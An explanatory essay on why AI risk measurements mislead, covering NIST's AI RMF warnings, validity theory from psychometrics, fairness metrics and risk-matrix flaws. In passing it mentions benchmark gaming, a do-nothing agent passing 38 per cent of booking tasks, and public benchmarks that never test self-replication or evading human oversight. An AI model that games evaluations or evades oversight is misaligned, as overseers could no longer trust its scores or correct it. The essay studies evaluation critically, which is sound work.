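# How measures of AI risk fail: oversimplification, gaming, misplaced reliance and unequal effects across groups

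## What NIST's framework says about measuring AI risk

A measure of AI risk is a number or grade that should show how much harm an artificial intelligence (AI) system could do and how likely that harm is. Companies that build AI systems publish these measures, and organisations use them to choose which systems to buy. Kristen Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance* that much of this measurement now uses automated tests, and that decisions about buying and deploying AI increasingly draw on them, particularly where an organisation has little time or money. The results can mislead, because a developer may have worked on the score without making the system safer, or because the number may not mean what readers think it does, even when everyone has acted in good faith.

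The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), or AI RMF, lists these failures in two sentences. It is a guide for organisations that build, deploy or use AI, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency that maintains the country's measurement standards. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of given objectives.

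NIST divides AI risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern concerns the whole organisation and runs through the other three. In the summary of an early draft in Egbo's *NIST's Current Challenges to AI Risk Assessments*, Map establishes the context of a particular system and frames its risks, and Measure analyses those risks and their impacts. In Manage, the organisation acts on what it has found. NIST wants organisations to give the most urgent attention to the risks they judge highest, and to halt development or deployment safely where the risk is unacceptable. An error in Measure therefore carries over into Manage, where a system whose risk was scored too low gets less urgent attention than it should.

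The AI RMF sets no limit on acceptable risk that could catch such an error. NIST leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance, meaning its readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives, within legal and industry requirements. So the organisation often chooses both how to measure risk and what level counts as too high.

### Risk, construct, proxy, metric and benchmark

NIST defines risk as a "composite measure of an event's probability of occurring" and of the size of its consequences, which can be good or bad. Harm may affect individuals, groups, organisations, society or the environment.

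NIST does not say which function should combine probability and harm. A common choice is to multiply them, so risk is *p* × *m* for probability *p* and harm *m*. A 1% chance of 1,000 injuries then equals a 50% chance of 20 injuries, since both come to ten expected injuries. But a function that gave extra weight to catastrophes would fit the definition just as well, and it would rank the 1,000-injury risk higher. Anyone who reports a single figure for risk has chosen a function, even if they don't say which.

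Nobody can observe future harm, so anyone who wants to measure it has to look at something else. Suppose a town wants to know how safely its new drivers will drive. Safe driving is the *construct*, the property one wants to know about but cannot observe directly, in this case because the journeys have yet to happen. The number of mistakes a learner makes in a forty-minute driving test is a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for the construct. A *metric* is a rule that turns observations into a number or a grade, such as one point for each minor mistake and a fail above fifteen points. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items together with a scoring rule, such as a written theory test that asks every candidate the same questions and marks them with the same key.

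For an AI system, the construct might be bias or the capacity to help someone do harm. The benchmark might be a few thousand questions with a rule for marking the answers, and the metric might be the share of answers marked harmful. Whether that share measures harm depends on the link between proxy and construct, and every failure on NIST's list involves that link in some way.

### The passage on reliable metrics

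NIST lists these problems in the AI RMF's section on risk measurement (section 1.2.1 of the PDF and 1.1.1 of the web edition, *Framing Risk*). According to NIST, experts do not agree on robust and verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness, or on how well existing methods carry over from one use of AI to another. NIST also warns that institutions often develop the metrics, and that the results may "inadvertently reflect factors unrelated to the underlying impact". Measurement approaches can be "oversimplified" or "gamed", can "lack critical nuance" or "become relied upon in unexpected ways", and can fail to account for differences between the groups and contexts that a system affects.

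NIST defines none of these terms there and gives no examples, but the driving test can supply some.

NIST's framework warns that metrics are often developed by institutions and may "inadvertently" reflect factors unrelated to the impact being measured. A driving test, for example, may last forty minutes because the test centre has to fit a certain number of candidates into a day. The timetable then affects the score, although it has nothing to do with safe driving. The word "inadvertently" means that the warning applies even to people who did not intend to distort the result.

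The driving test is oversimplified if a learner who brakes too late and a learner who parks badly both end up with twelve points. The examiner saw the difference, but the total doesn't show it. A lack of nuance is hard to distinguish from oversimplification. One workable distinction is that a test lacks nuance when the examiner never recorded circumstances, such as heavy rain, that would change the meaning of a mistake. NIST doesn't define the difference, and it seems to matter little.

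Gaming is the most familiar of these failures. Learner drivers, for example, find out which six routes the examiners use and practise those, which raises their scores without improving their driving on any other road.

Unexpected reliance occurs when people use a measure for a purpose it wasn't designed to serve. For example, an employer might take a driving licence as evidence that an applicant can drive a minibus full of passengers at night, which the driving test never examined. An unplanned use isn't always a mistake, but it needs its own evidence. In many countries a driving licence also works well as proof of age, because the office that issues it checks the date of birth.

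The last failure on NIST's list is not accounting for differences between affected groups and contexts. If every driving test takes place in a city, twelve points may predict one accident rate for city drivers and a higher one for people who drive home on unlit country roads. The town would see only that the same pass mark applies to everyone. After the list, NIST adds that harms may affect groups and sub-groups differently, and that the people harmed are not always direct users of the system. In the driving example, they could include pedestrians.

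Gaming is the only one of these failures that requires someone to try to raise the score. A measure can oversimplify, lose important detail, be relied on in unexpected ways or overlook differences between groups even when nobody games it, so a remedy for gaming may leave the other problems in place. If a driving test centre keeps its routes secret, learners can't memorise them, but the test still doesn't account for people who drive on unlit country roads. In July 2026, ExecutiveGov reports, NIST launched a testbed programme that evaluates AI models on sequestered data. Developers cannot easily prepare their models for test material they cannot see, but secrecy does not make that material a better sample of the harm in question.

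NIST describes several other difficulties in measuring risk. A company that deploys a system often did not build it, and the builder may use different risk metrics or not disclose its metrics. Results can change with the stage of the life cycle, because some risks are latent early on and increase as a system adapts. Risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in ordinary use. Some systems are inscrutable because their workings are opaque or nobody documented them properly. Where a system replaces human work, a risk figure means little without a human baseline, which is hard to construct because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. NIST also wants organisations to track emergent risks and consider ways of measuring them.

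While NIST's framework was still a draft, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2022) gave NIST a hypothetical example of how conditions in use can differ from those in testing. A system learns from records of shopping, commuting or office hours from before the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic then changes those habits, and the system's predictions become unreliable even though the system has not changed. If some people's habits change more than others', the new errors may affect one part of the population more. The example combines two of the difficulties NIST describes, because a measure that was accurate at the time of testing can be wrong a year later, and more so for some groups than for others.

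### What an unmeasured risk implies

NIST opens the part on measurement by cautioning that if someone cannot measure an AI system's risks appropriately, this does not mean the system "necessarily poses either a high or low risk".

People make the mistake in both directions. A company that has not tested for some harm reports that it knows of no problem, while a critic takes the missing test as proof of danger. Both draw a conclusion about the system from a fact about the testing. The company's mistake may be more tempting because, as NIST warns elsewhere in the AI RMF, people may assume that AI systems work well in all settings, and they often see them as more objective than humans.

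A failed measurement can still carry information about risk, depending on why it failed. Suppose a buyer believes, before any test, that one in five systems of a certain type is high-risk. If measurement fails equally often for high-risk and low-risk systems, the buyer's estimate should stay at 20 per cent after a failure. If it fails three times as often for high-risk systems, perhaps because nobody has yet written tests for the newest abilities, the estimate should rise. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives (0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1), or about 43 per cent. NIST's wording is compatible with both cases, because "necessarily" rules out only an automatic inference from a failed measurement to a level of risk.

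The caution leaves a practical gap, because NIST wants organisations to set priorities by assessed level of risk, and a risk that nobody can measure has no assessed level. In discussing risk tolerance, NIST also concedes that there may be contexts where a risk management framework "is not yet readily applicable". An organisation in that position still has to use its judgement to decide whether to release the system.

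### A voluntary text under revision

Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST published a concept paper in December 2021, a first draft in March 2022 and a second draft that August. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) presents the second draft as a response to feedback on the first. In its comment on the second draft, the ACLU asked for the communities that AI affects to have more than a "consultative" role, and for NIST to address the competing incentives of organisations that seek profit. NIST released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023. Later additions include a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note on critical infrastructure in April 2026, both listed on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

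The AI RMF is voluntary and written for every sector and every kind of use, although some state laws refer to it, which gives it added weight. In February 2026, the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations wrote to the Commerce Department, NIST's parent agency, which was preparing "targeted modifications" to the framework. They asked the department to keep the core structure, as ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reports. They said the framework gave all parties a common language and that companies had invested heavily in putting it into practice.

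NIST had planned a formal review of the framework by 2028 at the latest, but the White House called for changes sooner. Its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, tasked NIST with removing the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The administration said it wanted to keep federal policy from interfering with free speech in AI systems, and to have the systems that the government buys reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas" (plan reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

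Built In's *Trump’s ‘AI Action Plan’ Is Here, And It’s About What You’d Expect* called the instruction paradoxical, presumably because it removes subjects from a document in the name of free speech. The law firm Arnold & Porter advised in *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) that organisations relying on the framework may have to supplement it if they still want protection against the risks in question. Genevieve Smith's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* (2026) criticises legislative proposals that the administration published in March 2026, so its argument applies only indirectly to the revision of the AI RMF. Smith argues that the administration recasts the reduction of bias as ideological interference, even though researchers have repeatedly measured unequal outcomes, and that belief in a neutral technology is itself an ideology.

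The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The administration's complaint is about what AI systems tell people and which values developers build into them. Whether a risk measure is less accurate for one group than for another is a factual question that can be answered by comparing scores with outcomes, and an official who wants AI to reflect the truth has good reason to want the answer. Smith's evidence suggests that the administration sometimes conflates the two issues. She cites David Sacks, then one of its leading voices on AI, who in December 2025 called state laws against algorithmic discrimination "ideological meddling".

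Since an executive order of September 29, 2026, federal agencies have written "super intelligence" or SI instead of "artificial intelligence" or AI for the same technologies, though they do not have to change older documents, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. NIST's centre for testing AI models was first called the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

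No revised AI RMF seems to have appeared by December 2026. In mid-August the web edition still carried the clause on "differences in affected groups and contexts", under a banner announcing a revision in progress. At the end of September NIST's topic page on AI, by then titled "Super intelligence", still listed the framework. The clause mentions none of the three subjects that the Action Plan names, so a literal editor would keep it, but one who read "diversity, equity and inclusion" broadly might remove it and the following sentence on sub-groups. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that when NIST reorganised its consortium of outside AI experts in May 2026 to fit the Action Plan, it assigned one of six task groups to bias and limitations in generative tools. This suggests that NIST might keep such material in the framework.

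## Validity: when a score supports the conclusion drawn from it

Psychologists and educators studied the link between a proxy and its construct long before there were AI systems to test, because intelligence, anxiety and good teaching, like future harm, are hard to observe. They judge that link by its validity, the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score. They disagree about whether validity is a property of a test or of the conclusions people draw from it, and the answer affects how many of NIST's warnings are about measurement.

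### Reliability without validity

A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, provided the thing it measures has not changed. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) starts with the example of a person's height. Each measurement equals the true height plus some error, and if the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many measurements approaches the true height. Averaging does not remove errors that lean in one direction. The paper cites research which found that men and women both overstate their height on dating sites, and that men do so more often and by more. A man who adds three centimetres on every profile reports his height reliably but incorrectly.

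Each of his measurements can be written as *h* + *b* + *e*, where *b* is a constant error and *e* a random one with variance σ². The average of *N* measurements has an expected squared error of *b*² + σ²/*N*. If *b* is 3 cm and σ is 4 cm, averaging sixteen measurements cuts the second term from 16 to 1, but the first stays at 9 no matter how many measurements he takes. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models to grade other models, separates the two problems in the same way, with random error making a measure unreliable and systematic error making it invalid.

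An AI example is a filter that marks an answer as harmful whenever it contains a word from a list of obscenities. The filter marks the same answer the same way every time, but it flags a quotation from a novel that contains an obscenity and passes politely worded instructions for poisoning someone.

Agreement among graders does not prove that a test is valid. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) discusses tests in which a language model plays the customer whom an AI agent has to serve. It cites research that found larger calibration errors in such tests for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. Graders could agree on every conversation even if the simulated customer behaved unlike any real one.

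A very unreliable score is usually a sign of poor validity too. Jacobs and Wallach recount the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, whom a statistical model rated at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. But sometimes a score changes because the thing being measured has changed, as when adults get shorter with age or developers update their models.

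Cronbach and Meehl (1955) warn in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that validity may fall when the items of a test agree closely. For example, a thousand rewordings of one dangerous request would probably get very consistent answers, but they would cover very little of what people might ask.

### Kinds of evidence and the two basic threats

*Content* evidence shows that the items cover the construct. Cronbach and Meehl establish this by defining a universe of possible items and sampling from it systematically. *Criterion* evidence compares scores with an outcome the tester cares about, measured at the same time or later. A town could collect this evidence for its driving test by checking the accident records of people who passed.

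*Convergent* evidence shows that a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct, so it is only as good as those measures. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. COMPAS counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its scores would probably correlate with those of other tools that rely on arrests, but the agreement would not reveal that they all count false arrests and miss crimes for which nobody is arrested.

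*Discriminant* evidence shows that a measure does not track things it should be independent of. Cronbach and Meehl give a hypothetical example in which a psychologist defines creativity as independent of knowledge, then finds that a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with an arithmetic test. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in the creativity test is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for creativity, 36 per cent is a tentative lower bound for the relevant part. Creativity then accounts for between 36 and 84 per cent of the variation, which is a wide range but more informative than calling the test "valid".

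The arithmetic in the creativity test introduces *construct-irrelevant variance*, which means that scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. NIST's phrase "factors unrelated to the underlying impact" describes the same thing. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) mention a case in which scores on mathematical reasoning correlated with how often particular numbers occurred in a system's training data. Caban reports a cruder case from a preprint that examined ten benchmarks for AI agents, where an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline booking tasks.

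The opposite threat is *construct underrepresentation*, where a test leaves out part of what it claims to measure. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 public benchmark questions with the model capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. None of the questions covered self-replication, autonomous AI development or evading human oversight. Developers may test for these capabilities in private, which the analysis did not examine.

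In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) found a similar imbalance in research on AI ethics. They collected 791 measures from 257 papers and recorded which part of an AI system each one assessed. About 57 per cent assessed the model, 43 per cent its output, and only 25 per cent how people interact with the output (a measure could count in more than one category). Few of the papers documented how a measure related to harm that users experience. The search covered only computing papers and ended in early 2024. A measure of a model's output can be valid for a claim about that output, but it underrepresents the construct when someone presents it as a measure of how much harm the whole system does.

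### From validating a test to validating an argument

Cronbach and Meehl wrote their paper after a committee of the American Psychological Association had spent four years deciding what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. They addressed the problem that many traits have no adequate criterion for checking a test. For example, nobody has a list of truly anxious people to compare with the results of an anxiety test.

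Cronbach and Meehl proposed testing the theory and the measure together. They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. In further studies, scores also correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Of the two explanations, only anxiety fits all these results. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to observations a *nomological network*. When a prediction from the network fails, the failure alone doesn't show whether the fault lies in the test or the theory.

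The network can lead researchers to reject the standard they started with. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the sense of touch. Once physicists could explain why mercury expands, people trusted the thermometer over touch. Something similar could happen with AI tests that researchers now check against human graders, but it would require a theory of harmful behaviour as good as the theory of heat, which nobody has yet.

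Psychologists often fail to meet the standard of validation that some AI researchers borrow from them. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

In a 1989 handbook chapter and later papers, the psychologist Samuel Messick broadened validity to mean a single judgement about what scores mean and how people use them, based on every kind of evidence, including the consequences of that use. The educational researcher Michael Kane turned this into a procedure. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains that evaluators following Kane validate a proposed interpretation and use of the scores, not the test on its own. They set out the interpretation and use as a series of inferences, then find support for each, with more ambitious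 inferences needing more support.

Suppose a chatbot gives 20 harmful answers to 1,000 test prompts. An argument for releasing it might run:

1. The grader marked the answers correctly, so 2 per cent of them were harmful.
2. Another 1,000 prompts written in the same way would also give about 2 per cent.
3. Requests from real users would give about 2 per cent.
4. A rate of 2 per cent is low enough for a chatbot that schoolchildren will use.

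The usual 95 per cent confidence interval here runs from about 1.1 to 2.9 per cent and applies only to step 2. If a developer prints it beside the score, it provides no evidence for steps 3 and 4, which matter more to a school.

Reynolds adds that an argument may have good evidence for every step and still fail because the steps don't connect. One study may test a bare model on set questions, and another may test lawyers who check the output of a product built on that model. Both concern "legal work", but the second doesn't build on the result of the first. Sometimes a company skips the evidence altogether. Vendors of legal research tools cited the tools' design when advertising them as free of invented content, but an independent evaluation then found such content in answers to more than 17 per cent of queries.

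### Borsboom's causal definition

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that this tradition made validity too complicated. On their definition, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and makes the mercury rise. Its validity doesn't depend on whether anyone has evidence of this or on what people do with the reading.

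An advantage of the definition is that it requires more than correlation. Correlations are easy to find, and two measures can correlate because something else affects both. Among children, shoe size predicts vocabulary because both increase with age, but shoe size doesn't measure vocabulary. The definition also keeps a test's validity from changing every time someone draws a new conclusion from it.

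The causal definition creates a problem for measures of risk, however, because future harm cannot cause a test score today. At most, the score can be caused by a present disposition of the AI system, such as a tendency to comply with dangerous requests. The harm that follows also depends on who uses the system and what safeguards surround it. So on the causal definition, no test measures the risk of an AI system in NIST's sense. A test may measure a disposition, which someone then uses to predict harm. Kane's definition can include that prediction in what is validated, provided there is evidence for it. Under either definition, a buyer with a good measure of the disposition would still need to check the prediction.

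### Do the consequences of a test belong to its validity?

Messick counted social consequences as part of validity, and the question has divided the field since. The argument for his view goes roughly like this:

1. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports an interpretation and a use of scores.
2. People use scores in order to achieve something, such as better teaching or safer products.
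3. Evidence that a use fails to achieve its aim, or does serious harm along the way, is evidence against that use.
4. So evidence about consequences is evidence about validity.

An argument against it follows from the causal definition:

1. A test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.
2. What people later do with the scores cannot change what caused them.
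3. So consequences may show that people should stop using a test, but they cannot show that it is invalid.

Both arguments seem to work if one grants the first premise. The best case for the narrow view is that it identifies the fault correctly. If a government deports every traveller with a temperature above 38 degrees, the policy is cruel even though the thermometer works. Calling the thermometer invalid would send an engineer to look for a defect that isn't there. It would also turn a moral disagreement about deportation into one about thermometers, which no measurement could settle.

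The best case for the broad view is that the second premise of the narrow argument fails when people know they are being measured. Jacobs and Wallach describe American school districts that scored teachers by changes in their pupils' test results and used those scores to decide who kept their jobs. Schools manipulated the scores, and teachers taught to the test. The way people used one year's scores therefore changed what caused the next year's. Jacobs and Wallach also report that one widely used scoring system consistently gave lower scores to teachers in schools with more non-white pupils, poorer pupils and pupils learning English. Better teachers may have avoided those schools, but Jacobs and Wallach think it far more likely that the scores reflected inequality. Under either explanation, the scores' effect on people gave researchers a reason to investigate.

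A defender of the narrow view can reply that the later scores are less valid because their causes changed, and that we can say so without including consequences in the definition of validity. This seems right about the definition, but it doesn't address the practical worry that test makers will study only what counts as validity and leave the rest to others, even though there may be no one else to study it.

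Two of NIST's warnings, including the one about unequal effects, depend on whether validity covers the consequences of using a score. If a harm filter flags innocent messages because they are in a certain dialect, both the narrow view and Messick's allow this to be called a measurement error. The filter breaks measurement invariance, the condition that cases with the same true value get the same expected score whatever their group. If the filter is equally accurate for everyone, but a school expels any pupil whose message it flags and most of those pupils are poor, that is a policy error on the narrow view. On Messick's view, it also counts against the validity of the use.

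Misplaced reliance depends less on consequences. The employer who trusted a driving licence when hiring a minibus driver had no evidence for that conclusion, and Kane would fault it even if no accident happened. On the causal definition, the driving test is as valid as before and the employer has simply made a mistake. NIST lists both warnings under risk measurement, which fits the broader usage, although it doesn't discuss the dispute. The broader usage is probably more useful to an organisation that buys AI systems, because it requires someone to check the buyer's intended use too.

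### From "harmful output" to a number

Wallach and colleagues adapt a four-level scheme from political science to find where a measurement goes wrong. The *background concept* is everything people mean by a term. The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition that connects the term to observable things. The *instrument* is the tool for measuring them, such as instructions for graders, a scoring rule or an automatic classifier. The *measurements* are the resulting numbers.

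Their example is text that demeans social groups, but "harmful output" works as well. As a background concept, it might mean instructions for making a weapon, an insult, bad medical advice or somebody's home address. A parent, a doctor and a police officer would each put different things first. The danger is that when a company announces that harmful output has fallen, each reader supplies a different meaning and nobody notices the disagreement.

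Suppose the company defines harmful answers as those that give a reader practical help in injuring someone. To measure this, it needs indicators, which are variables that a grader could record. It might count workable methods, exact quantities and encouragements to act, and add up the counts. The definition leaves out false reassurance, such as a chatbot telling someone with chest pain to go back to bed. Leaving this out may be sensible if the company says so, but it is construct underrepresentation if the company then makes claims about harm in general. Adding up the counts is also a choice, and it gives every item equal weight, so an answer with five vague encouragements scores higher than one that gives a single lethal dose.

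Wallach and colleagues describe gaps in their own indicators of demeaning text, which included comparisons with animals, objects and diseases. In their examples, a colleague might point out that the indicators miss common slurs, and people with disabilities might object that the list doesn't include calling them "inspirational".

A measuring instrument can introduce errors even when the definition behind it is good. Graders without medical training cannot tell a dangerous dose from a safe one. A classifier may learn to associate long answers with harm and score length instead. A bug may drop one indicator from the total. If a company never writes down a definition, its graders have to supply their own. Wallach and colleagues say this happened with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks of stereotyping, where paid online workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation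 about a group could be a stereotype.

At the last level, the company runs the test and gets its 2 per cent. That figure is still easy to misread because it depends on the prompts used. Suppose every test prompt asked for something dangerous, while only one real request in 500 does, and ordinary requests never produce a harmful answer. The rate in use would then be 0.004 per cent, or 4 in 100,000. With ten million requests a day, that is still 400 harmful answers daily. All three figures could be correct, but a newspaper reader would draw quite different conclusions from each. Wallach and colleagues note that the choice of population and sample traditionally sits outside the four-level scheme, because social scientists often start from a dataset they already have. Evaluators of AI usually have to choose the population and sample themselves.

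The company should then check its results using the kinds of evidence described above. For instance, it could test whether its scores for harm differ from scores for mere rudeness. If they don't, the definition or the instrument may be at fault, and a second instrument built on the same definition can help show which.

The scheme's main benefit is separating arguments about meaning from arguments about technique. A nurse or a teacher can say what is missing from a written definition without being able to read a classifier's code. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers tend to jump straight from the background concept to the instrument, and Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, make the same complaint about measures of unfairness. The scheme takes time to follow, and Wallach and colleagues argue for it without experimental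 evidence that tests built this way predict harm better. They also accept that better measurements won't necessarily lead to better decisions.

### Fairness as a construct

Some disagreements remain even after a term is carefully defined. Jacobs and Wallach describe fairness as an *essentially contested* construct, meaning that people understand it in several ways that depend on context and sometimes conflict. Some think fairness means treating similar people similarly, while others think it means treating groups similarly. A system can meet a group standard and still wrong individuals in the group.

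Computer scientists often present definitions of fairness as rival formulas. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the formulas express different values, and that the mathematics hides the choice between them from the people the system will affect. Even the rule that similar people should be treated similarly involves such a choice, because someone has to decide which similarities matter. Two applicants with the same exam results may look alike to a university until it learns that one of them had a job throughout school.

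Validity evidence can show that a metric captures one stated understanding of fairness well, but not that this understanding is the right one. Readers can learn little from a low unfairness score until the developer says which understanding it used. Jacobs and Wallach also doubt that comparisons between groups can capture justice in its fuller senses, such as putting right a historical wrong. Someone who cares about justice in those senses might accept every number in a fairness report and still reasonably call the system unfair.

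### Whether AI systems have traits to measure

Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, was developed to measure people. Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as a postulated attribute *of people* that shows in their test performance. Someone who is good at arithmetic on Monday will normally be good at it on Tuesday, even if the apples in the problem now belong to Sophie instead of Tom. Language models can be less consistent. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites several studies in which paraphrasing or changing names shifted scores drastically. One objection is therefore that a test can't be a valid measure of a trait if no stable trait lies behind the answers.

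Wallach and colleagues share part of this worry and warn against giving AI systems tests designed for humans without adapting them. Researchers often use statistics to extract a few underlying abilities from many models' benchmark scores, as psychologists do with people's test scores. In a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns found that the main "ability" extracted this way tends to be a stand-in for model size, because larger models do better at nearly everything. Human populations have no equivalent design parameter. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, and which allows for measurement error. It fitted results from a public leaderboard better than the psychologists' usual method, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than a rival method from computer science. This suggests that the scores contain some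 stable structure besides size, at least for the models and tasks on that leaderboard.

*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, argues that a statistical model of how people differ does not show what is at work inside any one person. Likewise, an ability that neatly ranks 400 language models may correspond to nothing that makes a particular model answer as it does. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) adds that AI data may violate the assumptions of psychometric models, which often assume that a single ability drives all the answers. It proposes that evaluators publish every question and response along with the total, so that others can check. Its archive holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

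The force of the objection depends on what someone wants to conclude. Under the causal definition, a score is invalid if the trait it is meant to measure doesn't exist. But a developer may need to claim only that, on requests of a specified type and under specified settings, the system gives harmful answers about 2 per cent of the time. That claim requires correct marking and a fair sample of such requests, and it can be true even if the system has no stable character. However, it gives no reason to expect the same rate on requests outside the sample, which are often the ones that worry people about a new AI system.

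## Oversimplification: what is lost when risk becomes one number

Every measure leaves something out, so NIST's warning about "oversimplified" measures must mean something narrower. A measure can be said to oversimplify when it gives the same value to cases that its user would want to treat differently, or puts them in the wrong order. The same number can therefore be fine for one person and too simple for another. Temperature alone may be enough for someone choosing a coat, but someone taking out a sailing boat also needs to know the wind.

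Detail can go missing in four ways. A developer may define what it is measuring so narrowly that some harms are left out. An evaluator may average over cases that have little in common. A coarse category such as "medium" may cover risks of very different sizes. Or report writers may give a figure without stating how uncertain it is.

### Averages over unlike cases

Suppose that, of the 1,000 test prompts to which the chatbot gave 20 harmful answers, 900 were about everyday matters and 100 about medicine, and that 18 of the harmful answers were to medical prompts. The overall rate of harmful answers is 2 per cent, but the rate for medical prompts is 18 per cent. A pharmacist who relied on the overall figure would underestimate the medical rate by a factor of nine.

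*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites experiments by Uzunoglu, Li and Khashabi in which averaging AI benchmark results obscured weaknesses in topics with few questions. Averaging can obscure poor results for a small group of people in the same way.

Averaging over different kinds of risk is harder to justify, because they have no common unit. Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, expect that people will want an overall score that combines fairness, privacy, resistance to attack and other properties. Someone then has to decide how much a good fairness result can make up for a leak of personal data. A regulator and a business owner would probably choose different weights. For a system that checks factory parts for faults, fairness between people may not matter at all.

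Engineers have met this problem in failure mode and effects analysis, where they multiply a rating for the severity of a fault by ratings for other factors, including how easily someone would detect it. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects that better detection can greatly lower the score while the hazard stays the same. For example, detecting a gas leak reduces the danger only if someone then turns off the gas.

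### Coarse categories and the risk matrix

A risk matrix is a table with levels of probability along one side, levels of loss along the other, and a rating in each cell. Organisations use them for risks as varied as terrorism, road building and climate change (Cox, 2008, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*). A matrix would be an obvious tool for an organisation that wants to rank its AI risks as NIST recommends.

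Suppose probability and loss both run from 0 to 1, with a loss of 1 being the worst under consideration, and each scale is divided at one third and two thirds. The table below shows one natural set of ratings. The numbers are the expected losses (probability times loss) that can fall in each cell.

| | Low loss | Medium loss | High loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | Medium (0 to 0.33) | High (0.22 to 0.67) | High (0.44 to 1) |
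| Medium probability | Low (0 to 0.22) | Medium (0.11 to 0.44) | High (0.22 to 0.67) |
| Low probability | Low (0 to 0.11) | Low (0 to 0.22) | Medium (0 to 0.33) |

A risk with probability 0.35 and loss 0.35 falls in the middle cell, and one with probability 0.30 and loss 1.0 falls in the bottom right cell. Both are rated "medium". Their expected losses are 0.12 and 0.30, so the second risk is about two and a half times as large, but anyone who sees only the ratings will think they are equal. Cox calls this *range compression*. He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 per cent.

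Ratings can also jump between nearly identical risks. A risk with probability 0.33 and loss 0.66 (expected loss 0.22) rates "low", while one with probability 0.34 and loss 0.67 (expected loss 0.23) rates "high". Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains three conditions Cox proposed to prevent such anomalies. Every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one. A small increase in probability and loss should not move a risk straight from the bottom category to the top. Risks of equal size should get the same rating as far as possible.

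Cox proved that only one set of ratings for a three-by-three matrix meets all three conditions. The left column and the bottom row must be "low", the top right cell "high", and the other three cells "medium". This removes the jump but makes the earlier example worse, because the larger risk, with an expected loss of 0.30, now rates "low" while the smaller one, with 0.12, still rates "medium".

No other choice of ratings would solve the problem, because the two cells' ranges of expected loss overlap. The middle cell covers losses from 0.11 to 0.44, and the bottom right cell covers losses from 0 to 0.33. If the cells share a rating, a large risk in one would get the same rating as a small risk in the other. If their ratings differ, some pairs of risks will be ranked in the wrong order. A finer grid reduces the overlap but can't remove it, because risks of equal expected loss lie along a curve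 and the cell borders are straight lines.

Krisper retells an example in which Cox applied a US military standard to two fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the top rating for frequency, but the ten-pound spill would be rated more severe and therefore riskier. But the small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other.

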